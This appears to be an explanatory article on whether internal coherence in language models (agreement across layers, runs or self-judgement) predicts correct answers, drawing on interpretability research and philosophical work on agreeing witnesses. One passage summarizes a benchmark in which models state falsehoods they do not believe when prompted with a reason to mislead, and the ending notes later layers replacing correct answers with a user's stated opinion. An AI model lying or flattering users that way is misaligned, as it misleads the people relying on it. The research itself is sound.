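# Does internal coherence in a language model predict correct answers?

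## What internal coherence and correctness mean in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Because the prose offers few clues about which answers are right, researchers have looked for signs of reliability in the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Many of their methods measure some kind of order, such as whether successive stages of the computation point to the same answer, or whether the model gives that answer again when the question is repeated. Internal coherence is an umbrella term for any such measured agreement or orderliness. Correctness is whether the answer matches the facts, which someone has to check from outside the model.

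Most of the experiments use open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because outsiders can examine a model's inner workings only if its makers publish those parameters.

### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The right answer is Canberra, but Sydney is a tempting wrong answer because it is larger and more famous.

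Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and every layer of the model revises the list. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

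The revision is an addition. If *h* is the hidden state of a token, layer *l* computes

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *m* is the output of a block that works on one token at a time (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Because layers add, something that an early layer writes can survive all the way to the top. A later layer can also cancel it.

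After the last layer, a final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The conversion is exponential, so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. For example, "Canberra" might get 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.22. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question can get "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on another.

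### Reading the middle layers

The final step normally runs only after the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, also applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2 to get the answer the model would give if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes how these guesses converge fairly steadily on the final answer. For the Australian question, the lens might show nothing sensible at layer 5, "Sydney" at layer 15 and "Canberra" from layer 20 onward.

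Until the very end of the network, however, the logit lens gives some words more probability than the model's real output does. The tuned lens corrects this bias with a small adjustment that researchers train for each layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, uses an estimate of how a small change at a given layer moves the output. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that the Jacobian lens picks up answers a layer or two before the logit lens does on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

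A more serious problem is that a word can be readable in a hidden state and play no part in the answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" was readable both at the token for Dallas and at the end of the prompt, just before "Austin". When they replaced the Texas component of the hidden state at Dallas with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Across questions of this type, such edits at the city's token could redirect 92–98% of answers. At the end of the prompt, the model did not use the state's name at all. Agreement among the words readable in hidden states is therefore better evidence of what those states contain than of what produced the answer.

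### Probes, calibration and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from hidden states. To build one for correctness, a researcher asks the model many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, records the hidden states and fits a weighted sum of their numbers that separates the two groups. The probe succeeds if it also works on new questions. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy from the first token of the answer alone, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right. Like a lens, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

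A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate, by less than one percentage point on one set of questions and by about twenty on another. Much of the advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, and only a little from cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

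Most comparisons of coherence measures use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For example, ten correct answers and ten incorrect ones form 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the correct answer has the higher score in 80 of those pairs and the lower score in the other 20, the AUROC is 0.80. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

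A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Halving every probability that a well-calibrated model reports ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5.

A model's scores can rank conclusions well even when its answers are useless. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were invalid, and the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones at 0.887. That gap is part of the model's ordinary output, so finding it didn't require a probe.

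### Four kinds of coherence

Layer agreement is the share of middle layers whose decoded answer matches the final answer. A model scores higher if the upper half of its layers decode to "Canberra" than if it switches from "Sydney" to "Canberra" just before the end.

Run agreement is measured by asking a model the same question several times. If nine out of ten answers are "Canberra", agreement is high. A careful measure groups answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, the measure used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), does this. Comparing the runs' hidden states instead of their answers may give a different result. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found no detectable relation between how similar a Llama model's hidden states were across runs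 and whether its answers agreed (correlation −0.13).

The structure of a computation is harder to quantify. To find Australia's capital, a well-formed computation would go from Australia, through the concept of a capital, to Canberra, much as Gemma's computation goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin. A badly formed one would jump from "Australia" to whichever city appears beside it most often in text.

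Finally, self-judgement is agreement between an answer and the model's own assessment of it. For example, a researcher can ask the model in a separate prompt whether the answer "Canberra" is correct.

The literature often groups different kinds of agreement under one term. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, use "internal consistency" for agreement in the hidden computation, in the choice of tokens and in the finished text. Their own small demonstration is a good reason to distinguish the three. They asked Llama3-8B-Instruct how many full stops there were in a short string of punctuation. Four of five procedures for choosing the token gave 4. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, four of five runs gave 3. Agreement was equally high in both cases, but at least one of the majority answers was wrong.

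### Confidence, honesty and correctness

Confidence is how strongly a model favours its answer. Researchers measure it from token probabilities, repeated samples or a percentage that the model states. With repeated samples, confidence is nearly the same as run agreement. Layer agreement is more distinct from confidence. Every layer might put "Sydney" narrowly ahead at 40%, in which case the layers agree but the model is not confident. A model can also be confident without layer agreement, for example if "Canberra" rises from near zero to 95% in the last three layers.

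Honesty depends on whether a model asserts what it represents as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test this in *The MASK Benchmark* by comparing the model's belief, measured by its answers to neutral questions, with the truth and with what it states when a prompt gives it a reason to mislead. A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and honest if its statement matches its belief. For example, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia with or without a reason to mislead is honest but inaccurate, while one that answers "Canberra" to neutral questions and "Sydney" when given a reason to mislead is accurate but dishonest.

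A person can also be honest without being truthful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who in good faith repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

Their procedure does depend indirectly on coherence. To establish a belief, they question the model three times without pressure, and if the answers conflict, they record no belief. They therefore cannot classify a model with low run agreement as honest or dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

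### The four combinations

An answer can be coherent or incoherent, and right or wrong. The table shows, in idealised form, what a researcher would find in each of the four cases using a lens, ten runs and a self-judgement prompt.

| | The model answers "Canberra" | The model answers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | "Canberra" leads from the middle layers to the top. All ten runs give it, and the model rates it correct. | "Sydney" leads from an early layer and nothing displaces it. All ten runs give it, and the model rates it correct. |
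| **Incoherent** | "Sydney" leads until the last few layers, where "Canberra" overtakes it. Six runs in ten give "Canberra", and the model's rating is close to even. | "Canberra" leads in the middle layers, then later layers suppress it. The runs scatter over several cities, and the model often rates its own answer wrong. |

All four combinations of coherence and correctness occur in real models. Jiang and colleagues collected facts that Llama2-7B-chat got right under one wording and wrong under another. Through the tuned lens, right answers mostly became visible around layer 20 and stayed visible. Wrong answers appeared earlier and persisted to the end, so they were coherent too. But this classification depends partly on the lens, because through the plain logit lens the same kind of error became visible only in the last two layers and would seem incoherent.

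A model that answers questions about sound also makes errors early and keeps them. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines 73 clips for which the model answered correctly when given the audio but incorrectly when given its own written caption. The wrong concept had become dominant within the first fifth of the network in 59% of these cases and before the output layer in 85%, and the model typically never revised it.

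In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) give an example of the incoherent but right cell that is very close to the Australian one. When a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability in every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises only in the upper ones. They also found that LLaMA-7B's predictions for names and dates were still changing in the last few layers, long after its predictions for easy words such as "was" and "the" had settled. Their method contrasts the final layer with an earlier one and favours words whose probability rose late. It raised the truthfulness scores of LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That improvement would be hard to explain if late changes of answer were mainly a sign of error.

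*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) tests whether the internal representations behind correct answers stay the same when the question is asked in a different way.

In some incoherent, wrong answers, Jiang and colleagues saw the correct word become more likely at the usual depth before later layers made it less likely. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where this happens when models count letters. Incoherence can also appear in a model's written reasoning. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The model ruled out Sydney, considered Melbourne and Brisbane, and settled on Petersham.

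### The assumption under test

Methods that judge reliability by coherence assume that orderly processing is a sign of a correct answer. Liang and colleagues call a version of this the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis. Without the "almost", the hypothesis is false, because a model can be consistent and wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested vision-language models on eye charts whose symbols all pointed the same way. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, gave every symbol on a chart the same direction in 96% of trials, but its accuracy was only 43%. The open question is whether coherent answers are right more often than incoherent ones, and by enough to be useful.

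Good evidence for the assumption would be a coherence score with an AUROC well above 0.5 on questions that weren't used to build it. The result should also hold among questions of similar difficulty, because easy questions produce both agreement and right answers, so a score might detect only easiness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), for example, AI agents that took nearly the same steps on every run were right more often overall, but on the hard questions the scoring marked 52 of 61 such consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently, which still leaves some 36 consistent errors. A score that requires access to hidden states should also predict correctness better than the probability the model already assigns to its answer. Otherwise, there is little reason to use the hidden states.

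Some evidence suggests that right and wrong answers look alike inside a model, which would weaken the assumption. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five open models, including Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but the correlations were mostly below 0.3. Jiang and colleagues, however, trained a classifier on layer-by-layer curves that picked out wrong answers with 88% success. These findings may be compatible, since a classifier can find differences between individual curves even when the average curves are nearly the same. Jiang and colleagues also studied only one model and compared different wordings of the same fact.

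Even a good AUROC doesn't show which errors the score catches. In the earlier example of ten right and ten wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 could mean that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap mildly throughout. It could also mean that eight wrong answers rank below every right one and the other two rank above them all. Those two would be errors like "Sydney", which appears in every layer and on every run, and someone using coherence as a filter would accept them first. Farquhar and colleagues put such errors outside the scope of their method, which is meant to detect wrong answers that change from run to run.

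## When agreement is evidence of truth

The argument for trusting coherent answers starts from the premise that most of what people write is true, so a model that learns from their writing learns mostly truths. Once a model has learned a truth, it can reach it from differently worded questions, on separate runs and at successive layers of the network. Errors have no such common source, so they tend to differ from one another. If many of these routes lead to the same answer, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, that answer is probably right.

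Each step is plausible but can fail on its own. Text that is mostly true can still be mostly wrong on one question, for example where a misconception is popular. Routes to an answer that look different may depend on the same learned association. And some errors, such as "Sydney", can recur on every run instead of varying.

### "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness"

Liang and colleagues expect a language model to become more accurate overall when it is made more consistent. They assume the training text contains a large majority of correct statements, plus some errors that cleaning cannot remove. A model that fits this text learns probabilities instead of definite facts, so its answers vary. Making the model more consistent removes that uncertainty and strengthens whatever it has learned, more of which is true than false. They acknowledge that the model will also become just as confident in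 its errors.

Making a model's answers more consistent can raise its accuracy while also making some of its errors more consistent. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. On 80 of them it is right in 60% of runs, and on the other 20 it is right in 30% of runs. A single run gets 54 questions right on average. If the model always gave its more frequent answer, it would get 80 right and give the same wrong answers to the other 20 every time.

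Despite that gain in accuracy, agreement could no longer separate the 80 right answers from the 20 wrong ones, because the improved model's answers agree on all 100 questions. A model trained to be consistent may have the same problem.

Liang and colleagues restrict the hypothesis to questions that can be answered from the training text. They argue that many critics who found no benefit used puzzles that appear nowhere in that text or questions that need outside information. The restriction is sensible, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer often can't tell which kind of question it is. The argument is also based on what the training text contains rather than on a count of how often consistent answers are right.

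### Three agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have long studied the same inference with witnesses instead of computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so several of them would be very unlikely to choose the same one.

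Suppose the two answers to a yes/no question are equally likely beforehand, and three independent sources are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and all three are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If they agree, their shared answer is right with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93.

If all three copy one source 80% of the time and answer independently otherwise, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.343, or about 0.629. The table compares these cases with two in which the sources are independent but less accurate.

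| Sources | All three right | All three wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.93 |
| Each right 70% of the time, usually copying | 0.629 | 0.245 | 0.72 |
| Each right 50% of the time, independent | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.23 |

Copying makes agreement more common and less informative. The copying sources agree on 87% of questions and the independent ones on only 37%, so an observer who counted agreements would prefer the copiers. Ten independent sources that agree are almost certainly right (probability 0.9998). With the same 80% rate of copying, adding more sources doesn't help. Ten that agree are right with probability 0.70, slightly lower than for three. Ten independent sources would agree so rarely that unanimous agreement is almost certainly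 due to copying.

A filter based on agreement works better the more accurate unanimous answers are than contested ones. When the sources split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, with or without copying. Unanimous answers are right 93% of the time if the sources are independent, which is a useful difference, but only 72% of the time if the sources copy.

If each source is wrong more often than right, as in the bottom row of the table, unanimity is evidence against the answer. This is the most worrying case for anyone who uses agreement to judge a model.

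When a question has only two possible answers, all wrong answers are the same. But if the question is open, and each source is right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% of its answers evenly over 20 wrong ones, three independent sources that agree are right with probability 0.99. If 50% of each source's answers are instead the same wrong answer, and only 10% are spread over the others, that probability drops to 0.34. How widely errors are spread therefore matters as much as average accuracy, and researchers can measure it by checking how often wrong answers coincide.

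### Credibility and independence

Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility of their own. Laurence BonJour, who held that coherence alone can justify beliefs, disagreed. He argued in 1985 that if witnesses are independent, enough agreement between them will make truth the only plausible explanation, even if no single report has any weight.

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved Lewis right, given a standard definition of independence. For two independent reports of the same statement, the reason is that each report multiplies the odds that the statement is true by a ratio, the probability of the report if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false. A worthless report has a ratio of one, so any number of them leaves the odds unchanged, as in the 50% row of the table. Reports from a perfectly reliable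 source are certain to be true whether they cohere or not. Coherence can therefore only help with sources that are neither worthless nor perfectly reliable.

Two reports are independent, in the standard sense of conditional independence, if learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other once the truth of the matter is fixed. Such reports can still be correlated. Two good witnesses will often agree because both saw what happened. Conditional independence only rules out correlation that has some other cause.

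In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann use a murder case to show two ways witnesses can fail to be independent. One witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but the fit adds little support if the witnesses met beforehand to concoct the story. It also adds little if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it, even though they didn't confer and may not have lied.

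Partial dependence weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. Olsson makes this point about small influences between witnesses. The copying example shows how weak the evidence can become, since 0.72 is barely above the 0.70 that a single source provides.

### The impossibility results

Even when witnesses are independent and individually credible, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Two proofs show this for any measure of coherence.

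Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four attractive assumptions are inconsistent:

- Coherence is a property of whole sets of statements.
- It depends only on the probabilities of those statements and their combinations.
- For any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- The more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

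Their proof compares sets of statements from equally reliable sources. Let *x* be the probability that a source reports a statement when it is false, divided by the probability that it reports the statement when it is true. Reliability is *r* = 1 − *x*. If *a*₀ is the prior probability that none of three statements is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is, and so on, then the probability that all three are true, given the reports, is

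*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

The next table gives two sets with the same prior probability of being entirely true.

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, if *r* = 0.9 | All true, if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When sources are reliable, two false reports are so unlikely that the main risk is a single false report. That case has more prior probability in set A, so set B is more likely to be true at *r* = 0.9. When sources are weaker, two false reports become a serious possibility, which counts against B, and A is more likely to be true at *r* = 0.5. So whichever set we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

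Olsson's proof concerns the simplest case, in which two witnesses report exactly the same thing. Each witness either always tells the truth or answers at random, and nobody knows which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson fixes the probability that a witness is reliable but lets the prior probability of what they report vary. No measure of coherence can then both distinguish between such cases and always rank the more probable one higher.

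In a simple example, two witnesses to a crime name the same suspect. All suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and a witness who doesn't know the culprit picks one at random. Agreement is more striking with 100 suspects than with two, because it is less likely to happen by chance. If each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the culprit, the probability that they are right is 0.99 with 100 suspects and 0.90 with two. If each has only a 5% chance, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.55. Striking agreement is strong evidence when witnesses have a reasonable chance of knowing the answer, but it may not be enough to make up for each suspect's low prior probability of guilt.

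The same level of agreement between runs can mean different things on different questions. Nine matching answers out of ten on a yes/no question are not equivalent to nine out of ten on an open question, and interpreting either figure requires knowing how reliable the model is on that kind of question.

### Replies to the proofs

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that the proofs refute a stronger claim than the coherence theory needs. A defender can treat any two sets whose order changes with reliability, such as A and B, as equally coherent, and can accept that coherence doesn't distinguish between cases in which all witnesses say the same thing. That saves the principle, but it then doesn't apply to the kind of agreement that repeated runs produce.

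Meijs and Douven also suggest holding fixed the probability of each separate statement, instead of the joint probability of the statements as Bovens and Hartmann do. Meijs and Douven know of no counterexample under that condition, but they have no proof that none exists. They also suspect that the reversals depend on how one defines reliability. Schupbach found plausible conditions under which more coherence implies a higher probability of truth.

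In a review of *Against Coherence*, the book in which Olsson makes the argument in full, Huemer (2006) questions the assumption that coherence depends only on what the witnesses report. If one witness repeats an improbable story several times, the repetitions add little coherence. Several witnesses who each tell the story are much more impressive, even though the statements are the same.

According to Huemer, agreement can also be evidence even if no single report is, provided the sources are more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose two sources each say "yes" half the time, whatever the truth. They always give the same answer when "yes" is correct, and answer independently when it is incorrect. Both then say "yes" with probability 0.5 if "yes" is correct and 0.25 if it is incorrect, so their joint "yes" is right with probability 2/3 if the prior odds are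 even. This is a precise version of the premise that errors scatter. Huemer doubts that a philosopher could justify the premise in general, but we can test it for a language model.

Wheeler and Scheines, in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, argue that the evidential value of agreement depends on what caused it. In their example, two witnesses give the same detailed account of how Mrs. White killed Dr. Black. The police then learn that one of them was nowhere near the scene and had repeated what the other told her to say. The testimonies are as coherent as before, but the repeated one no longer adds any evidence.

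Their alternative measure, focused correlation, divides the coherence of the evidence when the hypothesis is true by its coherence overall. Coherence here is the probability that all the reports occur together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. In the earlier example of three sources with 70% accuracy, the copying sources have a coherence of 3.50 and the independent ones 1.48. Focused correlation reverses the order, with 0.52 for the copying sources and 0.68 for the independent ones, which matches how likely the unanimous answers are to be right. But calculating it requires knowing how the sources behave when the hypothesis is true, so someone has to check at least some of the answers against outside information.

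The proofs do not rule out a general tendency for coherent sets to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost all established measures of coherence. A tendency of this kind would be enough for an AUROC above 0.5, but Angere's simulations don't resemble a neural network closely enough to settle whether the tendency holds in one.

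### Which premises hold inside one network

If training text is mostly true, that is a reason to trust a model on average, but a user needs to know whether to trust it on a particular question. A model that is right 70% of the time may be nearly always right about European capitals and usually wrong about popular misconceptions. For questions about misconceptions, the 40% row of the first table is more relevant.

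Independence is harder to assess for repeated runs. The witness calculation requires answers to be independent given the truth, but runs that share weights also share whatever mistakes the weights contain. The runs can still be independent given the weights and the question, because the program can draw each answer separately from the same probabilities.

Two extreme models show the difference. The first has an independent 70% chance of being right on each run of every question. When three of its runs agree, they are right with probability 0.93, as in the witness example. The second is right on every run for 70% of questions and gives the same wrong answer on every run for the rest. Its runs always agree, but the answer they agree on is right only 70% of the time. Both models have the same average accuracy, and a real model probably lies somewhere between them. A thousand runs would measure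 precisely how often a model answers "Sydney", but they would not be a thousand separate observations of Australia, much like the repeated story in Huemer's witness case.

Rewording the question gives somewhat more varied evidence, because an error that depends on one phrase may disappear under another. But rewording can't remove errors that come from the training text. When different wordings call up the same false association, the agreement between their answers isn't independent evidence that the answers are correct.

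Layers are the least like independent witnesses, because each layer builds on the one before. If ten layers all decode to "Sydney", their agreement may reflect a single early result that later layers didn't change.

Another part of Liang and colleagues' full-stop demonstration is open to the same interpretation. They switched off all but one of the attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) in a chosen layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct. They tried two heads in each of three layers, and the model answered 0 and 0 for the lowest layer, 5 and 4 for a middle layer, and 4 and 4 for a layer near the top. They attribute the convergence to knowledge building up as each layer adds to the one before. That may be correct, but the same process would also pass a mistake on to later layers, and six results on one question aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

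Later layers depend on earlier ones, but their agreement can still be evidence because a later layer can act as a check on an earlier one. Suppose the answer that appears halfway through the layers is right 70% of the time, and later layers remove half of the wrong answers but none of the right ones. An answer that survives is then right with probability 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15), or about 0.82. If later layers removed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the probability would stay at 0.70, and if they removed right answers more often, it would fall. Agreement between layers is therefore informative only to the extent that these rates differ.

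Similarly, a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right if the model approves wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, failed to verify its own solutions to planning problems and problems like map colouring, and approved many wrong ones.

The statements in a model's written reasoning are not independent, because each new token depends on the text before it. Liang and colleagues describe a snowball effect, in which an early mistake leads to further statements that fit it. Olsson raised a similar difficulty about human memory, where remembering one thing makes a person more likely to remember others consistent with it. A long explanation that agrees with its own conclusion may therefore contain one error and many statements that follow from it.

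Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one run is wrong, whether or not the runs are independent or credible. Disagreement between layers doesn't mean the model's answer is wrong, because only the last layer produces the answer. If the leading candidate for Washington's capital changes from "Seattle" to "Olympia" in the upper layers, the layers disagree because the model has moved from a wrong answer to the right one.

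## Agreement between a model's layers

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, proposed layer agreement as a way to tell good reasoning from bad. Their name for it is "internal consistency". It requires neither training nor a second run, only access to the hidden states. For a model with *L* layers,

agreement = (number of layers from 1 to *L* − 1 whose decoded answer matches the answer of layer *L*) / (*L* − 1)

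The logit lens supplies the decoded answers. The count leaves out the last layer because it always matches itself.

Suppose a model with 32 layers judges two statements. "Olympia is the capital of Washington State" is true, and the model answers "True". Of the 31 earlier layers, 25 decode to "True" and six to "False", so agreement is 25/31, or 0.81. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but the model again answers "True", and 29 of the 31 earlier layers agree (0.94). Someone who trusted only answers that scored above 0.9 would keep the wrong answer and discard the correct one. Only experiments can show how common such cases are.

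### Correcting each layer's bias

Some layers favour one answer whatever the question. On one task, the next-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B always gave "True" a probability above 90%. Without a correction, whether it agreed with the final answer would depend only on whether that answer was "True". In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found a similar default in Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. When the model labelled the sentiment of a text, "positive" was on average the leading label until the last layer.

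Xie and colleagues correct each layer separately. For every question in the set, they divide the layer's probability of "True" by its combined probability of "True" and "False", then find the median of these ratios. The layer's answer to a question counts as "True" only if the ratio for that question is at least the median. For example, if a layer's ratios for five questions are 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, the median is 0.95, so the last three answers count as "True" and the first two as "False".

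This method works on a batch of true-or-false questions where the correct answer to about half is "true". It can't score a single question from a user without a reference set, and an open question has no obvious equivalent of the median.

The correction also means that a layer with no information about the question matches the final answer about half the time. If ten of the 31 layers were like this and independent of each other, chance alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 0.05. Real layers aren't independent, which makes the noise larger. A small difference in agreement between two answers is therefore weak evidence that one is more likely to be correct.

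### Right and wrong reasoning paths

Xie and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They put four tasks into true-or-false form: questions about a passage (BoolQ), tracking a coin through several flips (CoinFlip), and three-step deductions about fictional or real concepts (PrOntoQA and ProofWriter). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought), and the researchers measured agreement between layers at the answer itself.

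Reasoning that led to wrong answers had lower agreement, averaged over models and tasks. In one PrOntoQA problem, Mistral-7B had to decide whether Polly, who is a "jompus", is "amenable". The sampled path with the highest agreement (0.875) followed the stated rules to the correct conclusion that she isn't. The path with the lowest agreement (0.656) used a rule that isn't in the problem, "Jompuses are impuses", and got the answer wrong.

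They then used agreement to weight votes. The model produced 40 reasoning paths per question, and each answer received the summed agreement scores of the paths that led to it. If three paths end in "True" with scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60, and two end in "False" with 0.90 each, "False" wins by 1.80 to 1.75.

The table shows mean accuracy over the four tasks, in per cent. The "final-layer gap" is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens in the model's ordinary output.

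| Model | Single path | Plain vote | Vote weighted by final-layer gap | Vote weighted by layer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Weighting by layer agreement raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single path, but voting alone accounts for much of that. The gain was 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain vote and 0.2 to 1.2 points over the final-layer gap. When the models instead split each question into simpler sub-questions, the final-layer gap did slightly better than layer agreement on three of the four models. So the middle layers add only a little to what the output already provides.

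All 40 paths in the comparison answer the same question, so the gain can't come from agreement being higher on easy questions.

Some layers are more useful than others. Xie and colleagues also learned a weight for each layer from 500 further examples per task, which raised the means to between 63.8% and 81.1%. Weights learned on PrOntoQA worked almost as well on the other tasks. But a score with learned weights is partly a trained classifier, because it no longer treats all agreement as a sign of a correct answer.

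### Why written reasoning lowers agreement

Chain of thought made the models' answers more accurate and their layers less consistent. In Llama-2-7B, probes for the right answer became more accurate with each step of written reasoning. But by the last steps, the probes were more accurate in the middle layers than in the later ones, which suggests that the later layers did not fully use the information in the middle ones.

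This limits how far orderly processing can be taken as a sign of a correct answer. Among answers produced with chain of thought, correct ones tend to have higher agreement, but a prompting method with lower agreement can still be more accurate than one with higher agreement. Agreement scores are therefore only comparable between answers that the model reached in the same way. Suppose agreement averages 0.80 for correct answers and 0.74 for wrong ones when a model answers directly, but 0.70 and 0.60 when it uses chain of thought. A threshold of 0.77 chosen on direct answers would then reject most of the correct chain-of-thought answers.

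Xie and colleagues suspect that mistaken steps in the written reasoning confuse the model. Their analysis of the network's components suggests another explanation. Attention to the question and the reasoning was concentrated in the middle layers, while the parts of the MLP blocks that most favour the final answer were mostly in later layers. If a model has to process its written reasoning before it can reach an answer, earlier layers can match that answer only by chance, a delay that doesn't arise when a model answers from a first association.

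### Easy falsehoods and hard truths

How early an answer appears depends partly on how hard it is to produce. Gupta and colleagues traced predictions through four open models with the tuned lens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, and later layers replaced about 80% of those guesses. Words such as "the" became the top guess around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20.

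When Pythia recalled a fact correctly, one-token answers first appeared around layer 15, and the first token of longer answers around layer 25. When the models recalled a wrong fact, long answers took no more layers than short ones. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that wrong facts may be easier to recall, which would explain why the wrong answer "Sydney" can appear early and stay, while the correct answer "Olympia" has to replace "Seattle".

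Early layers can also assign high probability to a wrong answer. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined BERT-large, an older model with 24 layers, on a task with two possible answers. At the fourth layer, the wrong answer had a probability above 0.7 in about 12% of examples. Later layers can correct such errors, but they can also introduce new ones, for example by replacing a correct answer with the user's stated opinion.

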